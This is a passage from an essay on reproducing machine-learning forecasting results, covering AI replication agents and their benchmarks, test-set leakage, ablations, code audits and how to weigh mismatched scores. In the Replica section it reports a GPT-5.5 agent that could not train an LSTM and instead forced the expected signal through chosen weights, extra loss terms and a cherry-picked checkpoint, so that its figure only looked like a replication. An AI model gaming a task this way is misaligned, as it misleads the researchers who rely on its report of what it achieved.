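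A stronger agent made little difference once the toolkit was in place. GPT-6 Sol, a more expensive OpenAI model, had all 12 attempts accepted, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 had 11. At list prices, each accepted attempt by the cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, cost less than 25 cents for the new text it read and wrote, not counting the GPU or text it had already processed. Researchers can now afford to rebuild a small forecasting model several times and report all the results.

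### AI agents on other kinds of papers

Forecasting papers that use small models and standard datasets are probably among the easier ones to reproduce. Several benchmarks measure how well agents do on more varied research.

PaperBench (2025), an early benchmark, tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch without the authors' code. It graded the agents using a detailed marking scheme that the papers' authors had helped to write. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *RECLAIM* that most such benchmarks use papers whose code is public and works. Hiding that code is a fair test of programming, but it can't show what happens with papers whose authors released no code.

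Researchers took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and grouped them by what had been released with each one. For each paper, they chose in advance one result to reproduce, usually from the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the main claim. They also set a tolerance and a computing limit. A language model then checked the logs to confirm that the AI agent attempting the reproduction had obtained its number by running the experiment. The model's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

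| Authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The order is the same as Gundersen and colleagues found, but the rates are much lower. The 15% is based on only 33 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 32%. The groups also contain different papers, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the decline.

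Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the best available agents. They used four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and gave each model one attempt per paper. Unlike the forecasting agents, these agents had no prepared software environment. These conditions made the test harder than the one by Shen and colleagues, and the papers were also more varied.

Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their budget, so lack of computing power was rarely the problem. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow intended to prevent this kind of mistake. It divides a paper into separate targets and requires the agent to record evidence for each one, with automatic checks along the way,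 because instructions in a prompt don't give the agent a way to verify its work.

Stronger models do better, but they still fail on most papers in other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 93 tasks from physics, chemistry, biology and robotics, in which agents have to reproduce a key experiment using the field's specialist software. The organisers delete the agent's outputs, rerun its program, and score only what the second run produces. An agent fully reproduces a paper if it earns more than 90% of the points.

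The best of ten systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14%, though its average score was 59%. On 71 of the tasks, no system achieved a full reproduction. A system using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer relative of the model in the NeurIPS test, fully reproduced 7.5%. Using the strongest models in the NeurIPS test would therefore probably have raised its 15% result, though it is hard to tell by how much.

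The agents did worst at the last stage, showing that their results supported the paper's claim. On average they earned 43% of the points for this, compared with 63% for setting up the model and 62% for running it. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both of the first two stages, only 53 counted as full reproductions. Forecasting results are easier to check than antenna simulations, because the final check is usually a single error value on a known test set, while a simulation can produce a plausible but wrong answer in many more ways.

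*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) tests a looser form of replication. Its task set, Replica, consists of 310 figures from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026, mostly in machine learning. An AI agent receives a paper with one figure blacked out and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate it. If the full experiment is too large, the agent has to design a faithful smaller one.

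No agent's average score came close to perfect, and all of them did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that newer experiments need more computing power and that the models' training data includes less about them. An agent that successfully rebuilds a famous older model may partly be relying on other people's implementations in its training data, which it can't do for a forecasting paper published last month.

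The scores are hard to compare with a percentage error in MSE. A language model grades each attempt from 0 to 1 on criteria such as how well it supports the paper's claim and how faithfully it follows the method. When experts ranked a set of attempts deliberately chosen to be contentious, they agreed only weakly with the grader, and not much more with each other.

In an example close to forecasting, an agent using GPT-5.5 tried to replicate a 2002 paper on training LSTMs, the kind of network used in DeepAR, to generate regular periodic signals. When the agent couldn't get the training to work, it chose starting weights and added loss terms that pushed the network towards the expected signal. It then picked a saved version of the network that happened to show the right result, and the figure it produced looked like a successful replication.

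## If the numbers match, what could still be wrong?

If a rebuilt model matches the published error, then the paper's description and the rebuilder's own guesses are enough to reach about that score under the same evaluation protocol. The protocol may still be unsound, and the model may not work for the reason the paper gives.

### A DeepAR rebuild that matches on one measure

Zhang, Jiang and Ma (2019) rebuilt DeepAR in PyTorch in their public code repository, *TimeSeries*, and tested it on the Electricity data. They used the settings in the DeepAR paper, but their experiment differed from the original in several ways.

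| | DeepAR paper | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| ND | 0.07 | 0.063 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 0.452 |
| Training data | January to August 2014 | 2011 to August 2014 |
| Test data | rolling forecasts from 1 September 2014 | first week of September 2014 |
| Time inputs | age of series, hour, weekday | age of series, hour, weekday, month |

The rebuilt model's ND is 9% lower than the published value, which would count as a match under the 10% tolerance Shen and colleagues used. But its root mean squared error (RMSE) is 55% lower, which is outside that tolerance.

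A different formula probably doesn't explain the gap. Salinas and colleagues divide the square root of the MSE by the average size of the true values:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|y_i|}.$$

What appears to be a copy of the rebuild's code on OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, computes the same ratio.

Together, ND and RMSE set a minimum for the largest error. The sum of the squared errors can't exceed the largest error times the sum of the absolute errors, so the largest error must be at least RMSE²/ND times the average reading. For the DeepAR paper this is 1.00²/0.07, so at least one forecast missed by about 14 times the average reading or more, presumably for one of the few very large customers. For the rebuild, the minimum is only about 3. Either the two models handle the largest customers differently, or the test days differed.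 Salinas and colleagues don't state how many days they tested and refer to the MatFact paper for the procedure.

The longer training period may also have helped. It covers up to 44 months instead of 8 and includes three earlier Septembers, while the original training data include none. A model trained on how consumption changes at the end of the summer has an advantage in forecasting the first week of September.

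Zhang and colleagues trained for 20 passes and kept the weights with the best ND. They mention no validation set in their instructions. In the copy on OpenI, the evaluation function is documented as running on the test set, and the program can call it after each training pass. So they very probably chose the weights using the same week they report the score for. If the 20 versions were independent, the best ND would typically be almost two standard deviations below the average. The real advantage is smaller, because weights from successive passes resemble each other.

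There is no sign that Zhang and colleagues adjusted their settings to reach 0.07. If they had, the match would be much weaker evidence. Their result suggests that a DeepAR-like network can reach an ND of about 0.06 on Electricity when it has more training data and its weights are chosen on the test set. A fairer check of the paper would train on data from January 2014 onwards and hold back the last weeks of August as a validation set for choosing the weights.

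### When both sides share a leak

If the original experiment leaked information from the test period, someone who follows the paper faithfully will reproduce the leak and get the same low error. This is a particular risk with papers that decompose a series before forecasting it.

Decomposition splits a series into simpler components that add up to the original, such as a slow trend, a daily cycle and fast fluctuations. Common methods include the empirical wavelet transform, which separates the series by frequency, and empirical mode decomposition, which repeatedly draws smooth curves through the peaks and troughs. The network then forecasts from the components, which are often easier to predict than the raw series.

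The leak arises when researchers decompose the whole series first and split it into training and test parts afterwards. A three-point moving average shows how this works:

1. The series is 10, 12, 14, 20. The model will know the first three values and has to predict the fourth.
2. The researcher computes a trend for the whole series by averaging each value with its two neighbours. At the third step, the trend is (12 + 14 + 20)/3 = 15.33.
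3. The remainder is the value minus the trend, here 14 − 15.33 = −1.33.
4. The researcher splits both components by date and gives the model only the part up to the third step.
5. The trend and remainder add up to the original values, so the model can recover 12 and 14. It can then compute 3 × 15.33 − 12 − 14 = 20, the exact value it was supposed to predict.

A network could learn this rule from the training data, where the same relation holds, and then predict even a series of coin tosses perfectly. Wavelets and mode decomposition mix past and future values in more complicated ways, so the network usually recovers only part of the information about future values.

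*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) includes a lemma showing that the empirical wavelet transform has this problem, because each component's value in a given month depends on months before and after it. Mode decomposition behaves similarly. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites earlier work by Wang and Wu, who found that adding one data point significantly changed the components. It also cites 15 publications that decomposed all their data before splitting it. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a paper on electricity load, says that most forecasting studies that use decomposition apply it incorrectly.

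Walk-forward decomposition avoids this leak by repeating the decomposition for every forecast, using only the data available when that forecast is made. For the Texas load series, this would mean up to 3,481 decompositions for the test period instead of one, which may be partly why researchers avoid it. Decomposing only the lookback window takes less computation. A rebuilder can test any preprocessing program for this kind of leak by changing all the values after a forecast's starting point and running the program again. If the model's inputs for that forecast change, they contain information from the future.

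It is harder to tell how much the leak lowers published errors. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms*, using 91 days of 15-minute power readings from a Chinese wind farm. They decomposed the training and test data separately, so no test values entered the training, but each test input could still contain later test values. To measure the effect, they kept the trained network fixed and decomposed the test data in shorter blocks. Blocks of about a week or three days changed the error little, but one-day blocks increased it materially. They conclude that their main results are best-case figures and don't represent real-time forecasting.

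Even the one-day blocks probably left much of the leak in place. A day has 96 readings and the longest forecast covers 16, so if each block was decomposed on its own, five sixths of the starting points had the full forecast period inside their block. Strict walk-forward decomposition could therefore increase the error further. But decomposition is less reliable near the ends of a block, and shorter blocks put more readings near an end, so the leak may not explain all of the deterioration.

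A leaky procedure isn't always the more accurate one. *Comparative study of rainfall prediction based on different decomposition methods of VMD* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared monthly rainfall forecasts from whole-series decomposition, which has the leak, with those from a stepwise version that builds each input from past values only. Averaged over four sites in China, the RMSE was 16.44 for whole-series decomposition and 9.02 for the stepwise version. The comparison doesn't isolate the leak, because the stepwise model also predicted rainfall directly, whereas the usual approach forecasts each component and adds the results, which can also add up their errors. The only way to know what the leak contributed to a particular paper's results is to repeat the experiment without it.

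Rescaling with test data is usually a milder leak, but it can matter when the test period contains new extremes. Suppose electricity load ranged from 30 to 50 gigawatts in training and reached 60 in the test period, and the researcher rescales the data so that the minimum becomes 0 and the maximum 1. If the researcher uses the training range, the record load becomes 1.5. A network whose output can't exceed 1 can't forecast more than 50 gigawatts, so it will miss the record by at least 10. If the researcher uses the range of the whole series, the record becomes 1.0, and the network can reach it only because the rescaling used the peak load from the test period.

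*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common mistakes, describes two more ways that leakage can occur. Researchers sometimes summarise a whole series, for example by the strength of its seasonal pattern, and give the model that summary even though it changes over time. Leakage can also occur when a model trains on many series at once and one series contains information about another's future. If a model trains on one shop's sales through December and is tested on a neighbouring shop's December, its training data already includes the effect of that year's Christmas. Splitting all the series at the same date prevents this.

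Choosing weights on test data can also produce a false match. Suppose validation error is lowest after pass 12, when the test MSE is 0.300, but test MSE is lowest after pass 9, at 0.291. Authors who choose the weights with the lowest test error will publish 0.291. A rebuilder who does the same will probably get a similar figure, because both used the same unfair rule. A rebuilder who correctly chooses by validation error will appear to have built a slightly worse model.

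### Errors that cancel

A rebuild can also contain two mistakes whose effects on the error cancel out. For example, a fault in the network might raise the ND by 10% while a leak lowers it by about 9%.

| Network | Leak | ND |
|---|---|---|
| correct | no | 0.070 |
| faulty | no | 0.077 |
| correct | yes | 0.064 |
| faulty | yes | 0.070 |

If the paper reports 0.070, the version with both mistakes matches it as well as the correct version does. Someone who then finds and fixes the leak will see the ND rise to 0.077 and may conclude that the fix was wrong.

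A protocol error can hide a serious fault in the rebuilt model. Dropping the last test batch lowered PatchTST's error on ETTh2 by up to 17%, so a rebuild that drops it could match a published result computed on every window even if the rebuild's error on all windows were about a fifth higher.

The DeepAR rebuild by Zhang and colleagues could contain errors that offset each other. The longer training period and the selection on the test week would both tend to lower its ND. If its network also had a fault that raised the ND, the result might still be close to 0.07. There is no direct evidence of such a fault, but agreement on ND alone can't rule it out.

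Comparing more scores makes it easier to detect mistakes that cancel out, because two mistakes rarely have equal and opposite effects on every dataset, horizon and error measure. In the DeepAR rebuild, the RMSE was the warning sign. Scores for separate groups of series also help, since differences between groups cancelled out in the N-BEATS rerun's overall score. A rebuilder has little to compare when a paper reports only one averaged error.

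Even several matching scores may not be enough if none of them depends on the faulty part. ND, for example, is unaffected by the Telesens blogger's wrongly converted standard deviation. For a probabilistic model, at least one score should depend on the whole predicted distribution.

The most reliable method is to undo the known differences from the paper one at a time. For the DeepAR rebuild, this means training on 2014 data only, removing the month from the inputs, and choosing the weights on validation data. If the ND stays near 0.07 throughout, the match is less likely to come from differences whose effects cancel out.

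### The right score for the wrong reason

A faithful rebuild without any leak will reproduce a good score even if the component that the paper credits contributes nothing. Removing the component and training again, which researchers call an ablation, tests this. If *E* is the error of each version, the share of the gain that depends on the component is

$$\frac{E_{\text{without}}-E_{\text{full}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{full}}}.$$

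In the earlier Texas example, the model with the new layer has an MSE of 0.30 and the best earlier method has 0.33. If removing the layer raises the MSE to 0.328, the layer accounts for 93% of the gain. If the MSE rises only to 0.305, the layer accounts for 17%, and most of the gain comes from something else.

The full and reduced models should otherwise be as similar as possible. Removing a layer makes the network smaller, so replacing that layer with an ordinary one of about the same size is better. The reduced model also needs its own search for settings such as the learning rate, because the published values were chosen for the full model. Both models need runs with several random seeds, because the differences between their results are often small.

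Salinas and colleagues ran this kind of test for DeepAR by comparing it with a network that also used the negative binomial distribution but neither scaled its inputs and outputs nor sampled large series more often. The table shows the average error relative to the strongest earlier method, whose error is set to 1. "Parts" contains monthly sales of car parts, and the other two datasets contain weekly sales from Amazon.

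| Dataset | Series | Without scaling and weighted sampling | Full DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 1,046 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, smaller set | 39,700 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Amazon, larger set | 534,884 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Salinas and colleagues designed both components for datasets in which a few series are far larger than the rest, as in the Amazon data. Removing both components raises the error by 52% on the smaller Amazon set but by only 5% on Parts, where sizes vary less. This supports their explanation, although the 9% increase on the larger Amazon set is much weaker evidence.

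The averages also combine two kinds of forecast, one of the median and one of the level that sales should stay below 90% of the time. On the larger Amazon set, the components improve only the 90% forecast, where the full model's average error is 0.89, compared with 1.07 without them. For the median forecast, the full model's average error is 0.81, slightly worse than the 0.79 without them. Someone rebuilding the model who scored only median forecasts on that dataset might conclude that the components do nothing.

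This experiment removed scaling and weighted sampling together, so it can't show which of them matters. Salinas and colleagues also didn't report it for Electricity or Traffic. Even if a rebuilt DeepAR matches the published ND on Electricity exactly, the match doesn't show whether scaling or weighted sampling is responsible for that score.

Removing one component at a time can make useful components look useless. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little because the other compensates. For example, a model might rescale each window and also difference the series, both of which help it cope with a changing average level. Concluding that neither is useful requires removing them separately and then together.

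An ablation can't detect a leak. Liu and colleagues attribute a 25% reduction in one error measure to their decomposition. But removing the decomposition also removes the future values it leaks into the inputs, so the error would rise even if the decomposition helped only through the leak. Its effect has to be tested under a protocol that keeps future values out of the inputs.

### What released code would reveal

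Many of these faults are easier to find in a program than in a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that code can contain mistakes, such as training on the test data, that invalidate an experiment but don't appear in the written description.

| Fault | What released code would show |
|---|---|
| Decomposing or rescaling before the split | the order of the steps |
| Choosing weights on test data | which data the selection used, if the training script is included |
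| Keeping the best of many runs | usually nothing, because discarded runs leave no trace |
| Cancelling errors in a rebuild | where the two programs differ |
| A component that does nothing | which lines to remove before training again |

Rerunning code only repeats its mistakes, so someone has to read it, and forecasting code can be hard to read. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, the journal version of the guide to common mistakes, explains that forecasters often retrain a model as time passes, so test data legitimately become training data later. This makes it hard to separate the training code from the evaluation code, and outsiders often have to trust that the software is correct.

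AI agents can now do some of this reading. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues introduced AuditOwl, a program that uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its code. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical NeurIPS 2025 papers. A second pass tried to refute each finding before the system reported it. About half of the findings came with a small program that readers can run to check them.

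They could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. This is a much higher share than the 49% that Hicsonmez and colleagues found for the same conference, probably in part because the 49% figure also covered theoretical papers.

AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most involved incomplete code or code that did something different from what the paper described. It also found technical bugs and serious methodological problems. Only 8% of the papers had code that it could find for every result it tried to trace. Releasing some code is therefore much more common than releasing all the code needed to check a paper.

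Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's 609 findings, drawn from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. If that rate holds for all 609, about 550 are real and worth knowing about. The researchers didn't measure how many mistakes AuditOwl missed, so a paper with no reported discrepancies may still have a leak.

The 8% figure might improve if authors had to state which program produces each result. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a review process in which authors list the code that produces each figure and table of results. An agent then examines the code, runs it where possible, compares the output with the paper, and reports which results it couldn't verify. If it finds a problem and a reviewer approves a request to the authors, they have to respond, and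 the agent checks the revised code.

Audits of this kind are most useful for forecasting when the agent also checks the protocol, because comparing outputs alone would not reveal that the series was decomposed before the train-test split.

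## If the numbers do not match, who is wrong?

Suppose a paper reports an MSE of 0.30 on the Texas load series, and a careful reproduction averages 0.36 over five runs. Different seeds rarely produce a 20% gap, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the error is in the paper, the new code or a guessed setting.

### Every rebuild tests several assumptions

In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never test one hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny particles. The theory, combined with assumptions about how air and water act on those particles, implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the opposite. Duhem pointed out that this refuted only the combination, so a physicist could keep the particle theory and change one of the other assumptions.

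A rebuild has the same structure. Let *C* be the claim that the model, trained as the paper describes, scores about 0.30. Let *A*₁ to *A*ₖ be everything else the rebuilder relies on, such as the version of the dataset, each guessed setting and the correctness of the new code. Then

$$C\ \text{and}\ A_1\ \text{and}\ \dots\ \text{and}\ A_k\ \Rightarrow\ \text{match}.$$

A mismatch implies only that the published result is wrong or that at least one of the rebuilder's assumptions is false. If the rebuilder makes five assumptions, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, all five hold only 59% of the time. If any false assumption is enough to spoil the result, the rebuilder will fail to match a correct paper about four times in ten.

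Rebuilders can test the data loading, the loss and each layer of their own program separately. They can't do this with the original program, so they have to infer its faults from the published scores. Duhem saw a similar limit in physics. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting him, rather than a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one by one.

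Authors can also defend a published result indefinitely by blaming one assumption after another. Duhem thought that "good sense" eventually settles such disputes, but that vanity delays this by making scientists too lenient towards their own work and too severe towards other people's. The same bias affects people rebuilding a model, since a failed reproduction is more interesting to report than a bug in their own code.

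### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem in *The Seven Sexes* (1975), a study of physicists searching for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but six other experiments found nothing. Physicists could recognise a good detector by its correct results, but they disagreed about which result was correct. Collins wrote that there are "no direct measures of the proper execution of a skill" other than getting the right result. He later called this problem the experimenter's regress. In forecasting, the authors can claim that any competent rebuilder would get 0.30, and a critic can reply that competent rebuilders get 0.36.

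*Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) gives Allan Franklin's reply that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. Weber's critics exchanged data and programs and reanalysed their own data with his preferred method. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their analysis picked up the pulses while Weber's did not. Weber also admitted a programming error that had produced false detections.

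In his comments on *Changing Order* (1985), Collins replies that Weber could have rejected this test because artificial pulses might not resemble gravitational waves. He adds that he never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, considers the case atypical because calibration is adequate in most experiments. *The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002) treats Collins's argument as a form of scepticism. If this is right, the argument is no more a reason to distrust rebuilds than to distrust any other measurement.

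Failed replications can also expose unstated assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes an example from the philosopher Uljana Feest. When psychologists failed to confirm that listening to Mozart improves spatial ability, the original researcher replied that the effect concerned only one kind of spatial ability, a narrower claim that others could then test. Similarly, a forecasting author might respond to a failed rebuild by explaining that the model needs a lookback of 336 hours. The rebuilder can check this, although the new condition makes the original claim less general.

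Forecasting seems closer to Franklin's ordinary case than to Weber's, because researchers have already reproduced the scores of some simple models on public datasets. A rebuilder who reproduces one of these established scores demonstrates some competence without relying on the disputed score. Collins (2016) similarly argues that once physicists had accepted a detection of gravitational waves, they could judge later experiments by their outcomes.

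### How much should a mismatch count?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to update confidence in a paper after a rebuild. Let *T* be the claim that the published score is obtainable as the paper describes. Suppose a reader initially gives *T* a probability of 0.80. The reader also thinks that a rebuild has a 0.6 chance of matching if *T* is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. These numbers are only illustrative. Then

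$$P(T\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.80\times 0.6}{0.80\times 0.6+0.20\times 0.1}=0.96,$$

$$P(T\mid\text{mismatch})=\frac{0.80\times 0.4}{0.80\times 0.4+0.20\times 0.9}=0.64.$$

A second, independent mismatch lowers the probability from 0.64 to about 0.44.

With these inputs, one match outweighs two mismatches, and a reader who sees all three would put the probability that the claim is true at 0.83. This is because people who rebuild a model often fail to match a true claim but seldom match a false one by accident. The table shows how the results change when one input changes.

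| Change to the inputs | After a match | After one mismatch | After two mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| reader starts at 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| chance of matching a true claim is 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| chance of matching a true claim is 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| chance of matching a false claim is 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The third row might describe a skilled person rebuilding the model from a complete paper, where a single mismatch is serious evidence against the published result. The fourth might describe a vague paper, where even two mismatches change little. Failed rebuilds therefore count less against a poorly written paper. The last row could apply to someone who adjusts the settings until the score approaches the published one, which makes a match less informative.

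Raff's experience gives some support for starting as high as 0.80. He rarely suspected that a paper he couldn't reproduce was false or based on a seriously flawed program. He mostly blamed unclear notation, missing steps, derivations left to the reader, and "minor" settings that turned out to matter a lot. But he is relying on memory, because he didn't record the reasons at the time.

An overall success rate can't establish both how many published claims are true and how often a rebuild matches the true ones. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced a third of the papers that had no available code. That rate would be expected if 80% of claims were true and a rebuild matched 39% of the true ones, but also if 47% were true and a rebuild matched 60% of those. After one mismatch, the probability that the paper is right is 0.73 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

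Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, apply the same reasoning to someone who admires the original researcher and starts out 50 times as confident that a result is true as that it is false. After ten failed replications of varying quality, that ratio falls to 0.54, a probability of about 0.35. The admirer now thinks the result is more likely false than true, although no single failure was decisive.

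### When two rebuilds share a guess

Multiplying the evidence from several rebuilds is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose two people rebuild a correct paper and both guess the data split from the same tutorial. The tutorial has a 75% chance of being right. If it is right, each rebuild has an 80% chance of matching, and if it is wrong, neither can match. Each rebuild still has a 0.6 chance of matching overall, as before. But the chance that both fail is

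$$0.25+0.75\times 0.2^2=0.28,$$

compared with 0.4² = 0.16 for independent rebuilds. If rebuilds of a false claim still fail independently, two mismatches lower the reader's confidence from 0.80 to 0.58 instead of 0.44. If the shared guess decided everything, the second mismatch would add no information at all.

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, all nine rejected attempts made without the toolkit's guidance had split ETTh1 in the wrong place. Because they shared this mistake, they should not be counted as nine separate pieces of evidence against the papers. Matches can share a cause too, for example if two rebuilders copy the same leaky preprocessing. A second rebuild is most useful when someone else writes it, starts from different code and chooses the missing settings without seeing the first rebuilder's choices.

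### Six versions of GRU4Rec

Programmers can make serious mistakes even when they can read the original code. The best evidence comes from GRU4Rec, a network that predicts which product a visitor to an online shop will look at next. It is built around a GRU, a simpler relative of DeepAR's LSTM. The official code has long been public, but it uses Theano, a discontinued library, so several people have rewritten it.

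In *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) used five public datasets to compare six of these unofficial versions with the official version of GRU4Rec, which Hidasi co-created. They left the version in Microsoft's Recommenders collection out of the accuracy tests because they found it was a different algorithm with the same name. It also couldn't rank even a small product catalogue in a reasonable time.

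The other five all lacked at least one feature that improves accuracy, and four also had bugs. To separate the two problems, Hidasi and Czapp fixed many of the bugs and ran the official code with the missing features switched off. The table shows how far recall fell below that of the full official version. Recall is the share of cases in which the next product the visitor viewed was among the top 20 recommendations. The ranges cover the five datasets, using the only loss function that all five versions offer.

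| Version | As released | After fixes | Official code without the missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 79–91% | 37–62% | 30–42% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 43–94% | 32–49% | 32–44% |
| Recpack | 9–51% | 6–42% | 1–14% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 6–36% | 1–21% | 1–14% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 2–23% | no fixes | 2–14% |

In the most extreme case, a version scored 99.63% below the official code. Torch-GRU4Rec was the most faithful, although a typo prevented it from running until Hidasi and Czapp corrected it.

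Many of the bugs would be hard to notice without reading the code. In one version, the dropout setting gave the share of the network to keep instead of the share to switch off. In another, part of the dropout setting had no effect. KerasGRU4Rec ended each pass over the training data as soon as too few sessions remained to fill a batch, much as Informer dropped test windows.

The versions also shared some problems. GRU4REC-pytorch and KerasGRU4Rec both cleared the network's memory at the wrong moments. None of the five could use the same embedding for a product as an input and as a possible recommendation. Their developers worked separately and in different libraries, but all five versions lacked momentum, an optimizer option that the official code uses, because the corresponding optimizers built into PyTorch and TensorFlow don't offer it.

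Fixing bugs didn't always help. With a second loss function, Recpack's recall on one dataset was 33% below the official version as released and 51% below it after the fixes. The original bugs may have partly cancelled out, or the corrected program may have needed different settings. Hidasi and Czapp tuned the settings only for the official code, so the unofficial versions probably look somewhat worse than they would if tuned separately.

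These programmers weren't necessarily trying to match a published score, so a careful rebuilder should do better. But they could compare their work with the official program at every step, which is impossible when the code is unavailable, and GRU4Rec is a fairly simple network. When a rebuilt forecasting model performs much worse than the paper reports, researchers should usually suspect the rebuild first.

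### Where to look first

It makes sense to begin with quick checks that rule out many causes at once, starting with reproducing a simple baseline from the same table as the disputed score. A forecast that repeats last week's values needs no training, so its score depends only on the data and the protocol, and a mismatch suggests that one of them differs from the paper's. A linear model such as DLinear is almost as good for this check because its results barely vary between seeds.

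If the scores for the rebuilt network and the baseline are both about 20% higher than published, the data or protocol is probably wrong. If the baseline matches to three decimal places, the fault is more likely in the network or its training. This check works best with a baseline the authors ran themselves, because a score copied from an older paper may come from a different protocol.

The next step is to check the data and windows, which also needs no training. The rebuilder can compare the number of rows and series with the paper, print the first and last date of each split, and look at a few windows by hand. The number of test windows is especially useful to check. For ETTh2 at a horizon of 720 hours there should be 2,161, and a program that evaluates only 2,048 has dropped the last batch of 113. Checking the data before working on the network avoids tuning a model to compensate for the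 wrong data.

The rebuilder can then train the network on a tiny sample, perhaps ten windows, with dropout and early stopping turned off. A network with tens of thousands of weights should be able to memorise ten windows almost perfectly. If it can't, the likely cause is a bug in the network, the loss or the optimizer, and guessing new settings would waste time. This test should expose the bug in GRU4Rec_Tensorflow, whose optimizer started from a value that prevented the network from learning properly. It would probably miss an absent feature, because a network without that feature can still memorise a small sample. For a probabilistic model like DeepAR, the loss has no minimum at zero, so the rebuilder should check that the predicted means approach the true values.

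The guessed settings are worth varying only after that, one at a time and on validation data. With six settings and three plausible values for each, this takes 13 training runs, compared with 729 to try every combination. If changing one setting shifts the validation error by about as much as the unexplained gap, that setting is a plausible cause. If none of them changes it much, the missing settings probably aren't the cause, unless several wrong guesses reinforce each other.

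Once the model runs correctly, the pattern of discrepancies across datasets and horizons can help narrow down their cause. This step comes late because it requires a full set of results, and unfixed bugs would obscure the pattern. The causes in the table are plausible starting points, but several can produce similar patterns.

| Pattern | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| On one dataset, every model's MAE is 10% too high and its MSE 21% too high | rescaling with a different standard deviation |
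| Small datasets match, but those with hundreds of series don't | a different set of series, or a poor guess for the batch size |
| The gap jumps irregularly between horizons | a dropped last batch, whose size depends on the horizon |
| The gap grows steadily with the horizon | a different lookback, or a fault in how the model produces later steps |
| Nearly every score is a few percent too high | the paper reports its best runs, or the rebuilt model needs more training |
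| Everything matches except one prominent benchmark | an unreported ensemble or similar technique |

The first row follows from the formulas. If all errors are 1.1 times as large, the MAE rises by 10% and the MSE by 1.1² − 1 = 21%. The last row is based on an observation by Hicsonmez and colleagues about image segmentation, where a program labels every pixel of a picture. They have seen papers whose basic method was fully reproducible on one dataset, but whose score on a competitive benchmark depended on ensembling or other techniques that the papers barely mentioned.

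### Asking the authors

The last step is to write to the authors. By this point the rebuilder can ask a precise question, such as which loss weight they used on the Traffic dataset or how many test windows they scored. The authors can answer that in one line, even if they can't share the code.

Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%), but only one of the other 24 (4%). No other feature he recorded for individual papers predicted success as well. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that help from authors raised reproducibility to 85%, but the data don't show that the replies caused the whole difference. Authors with sound results and clear notes may be more willing to answer. Raff also suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

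Comparing his 85% success rate when authors replied with his overall rate of 63.5% is also misleading. He reproduced about 68% of the 205 papers whose authors he didn't contact, and he probably wrote mainly about papers that were giving him trouble. His 4% success rate when authors didn't reply supports this, because an unanswered email can't make a paper harder to reproduce.

Help from authors made less difference in a study where researchers already had the code. According to *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024), Collberg and Proebsting tried to run code from 601 papers on computer systems. With plenty of time, they succeeded in 48.3% of cases without help from the authors and 54.0% with it. Researchers who have the code can probably find answers in it to many questions they would otherwise have to ask.

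A result that can be reproduced only with private help isn't verified by the paper alone. If the authors supply a missing loss weight by email and the numbers then match, this shows that the paper and the email together are sufficient, but the next reader has only the paper. A paper that needs an unpublished explanation hardly meets Raff's standard of completeness.

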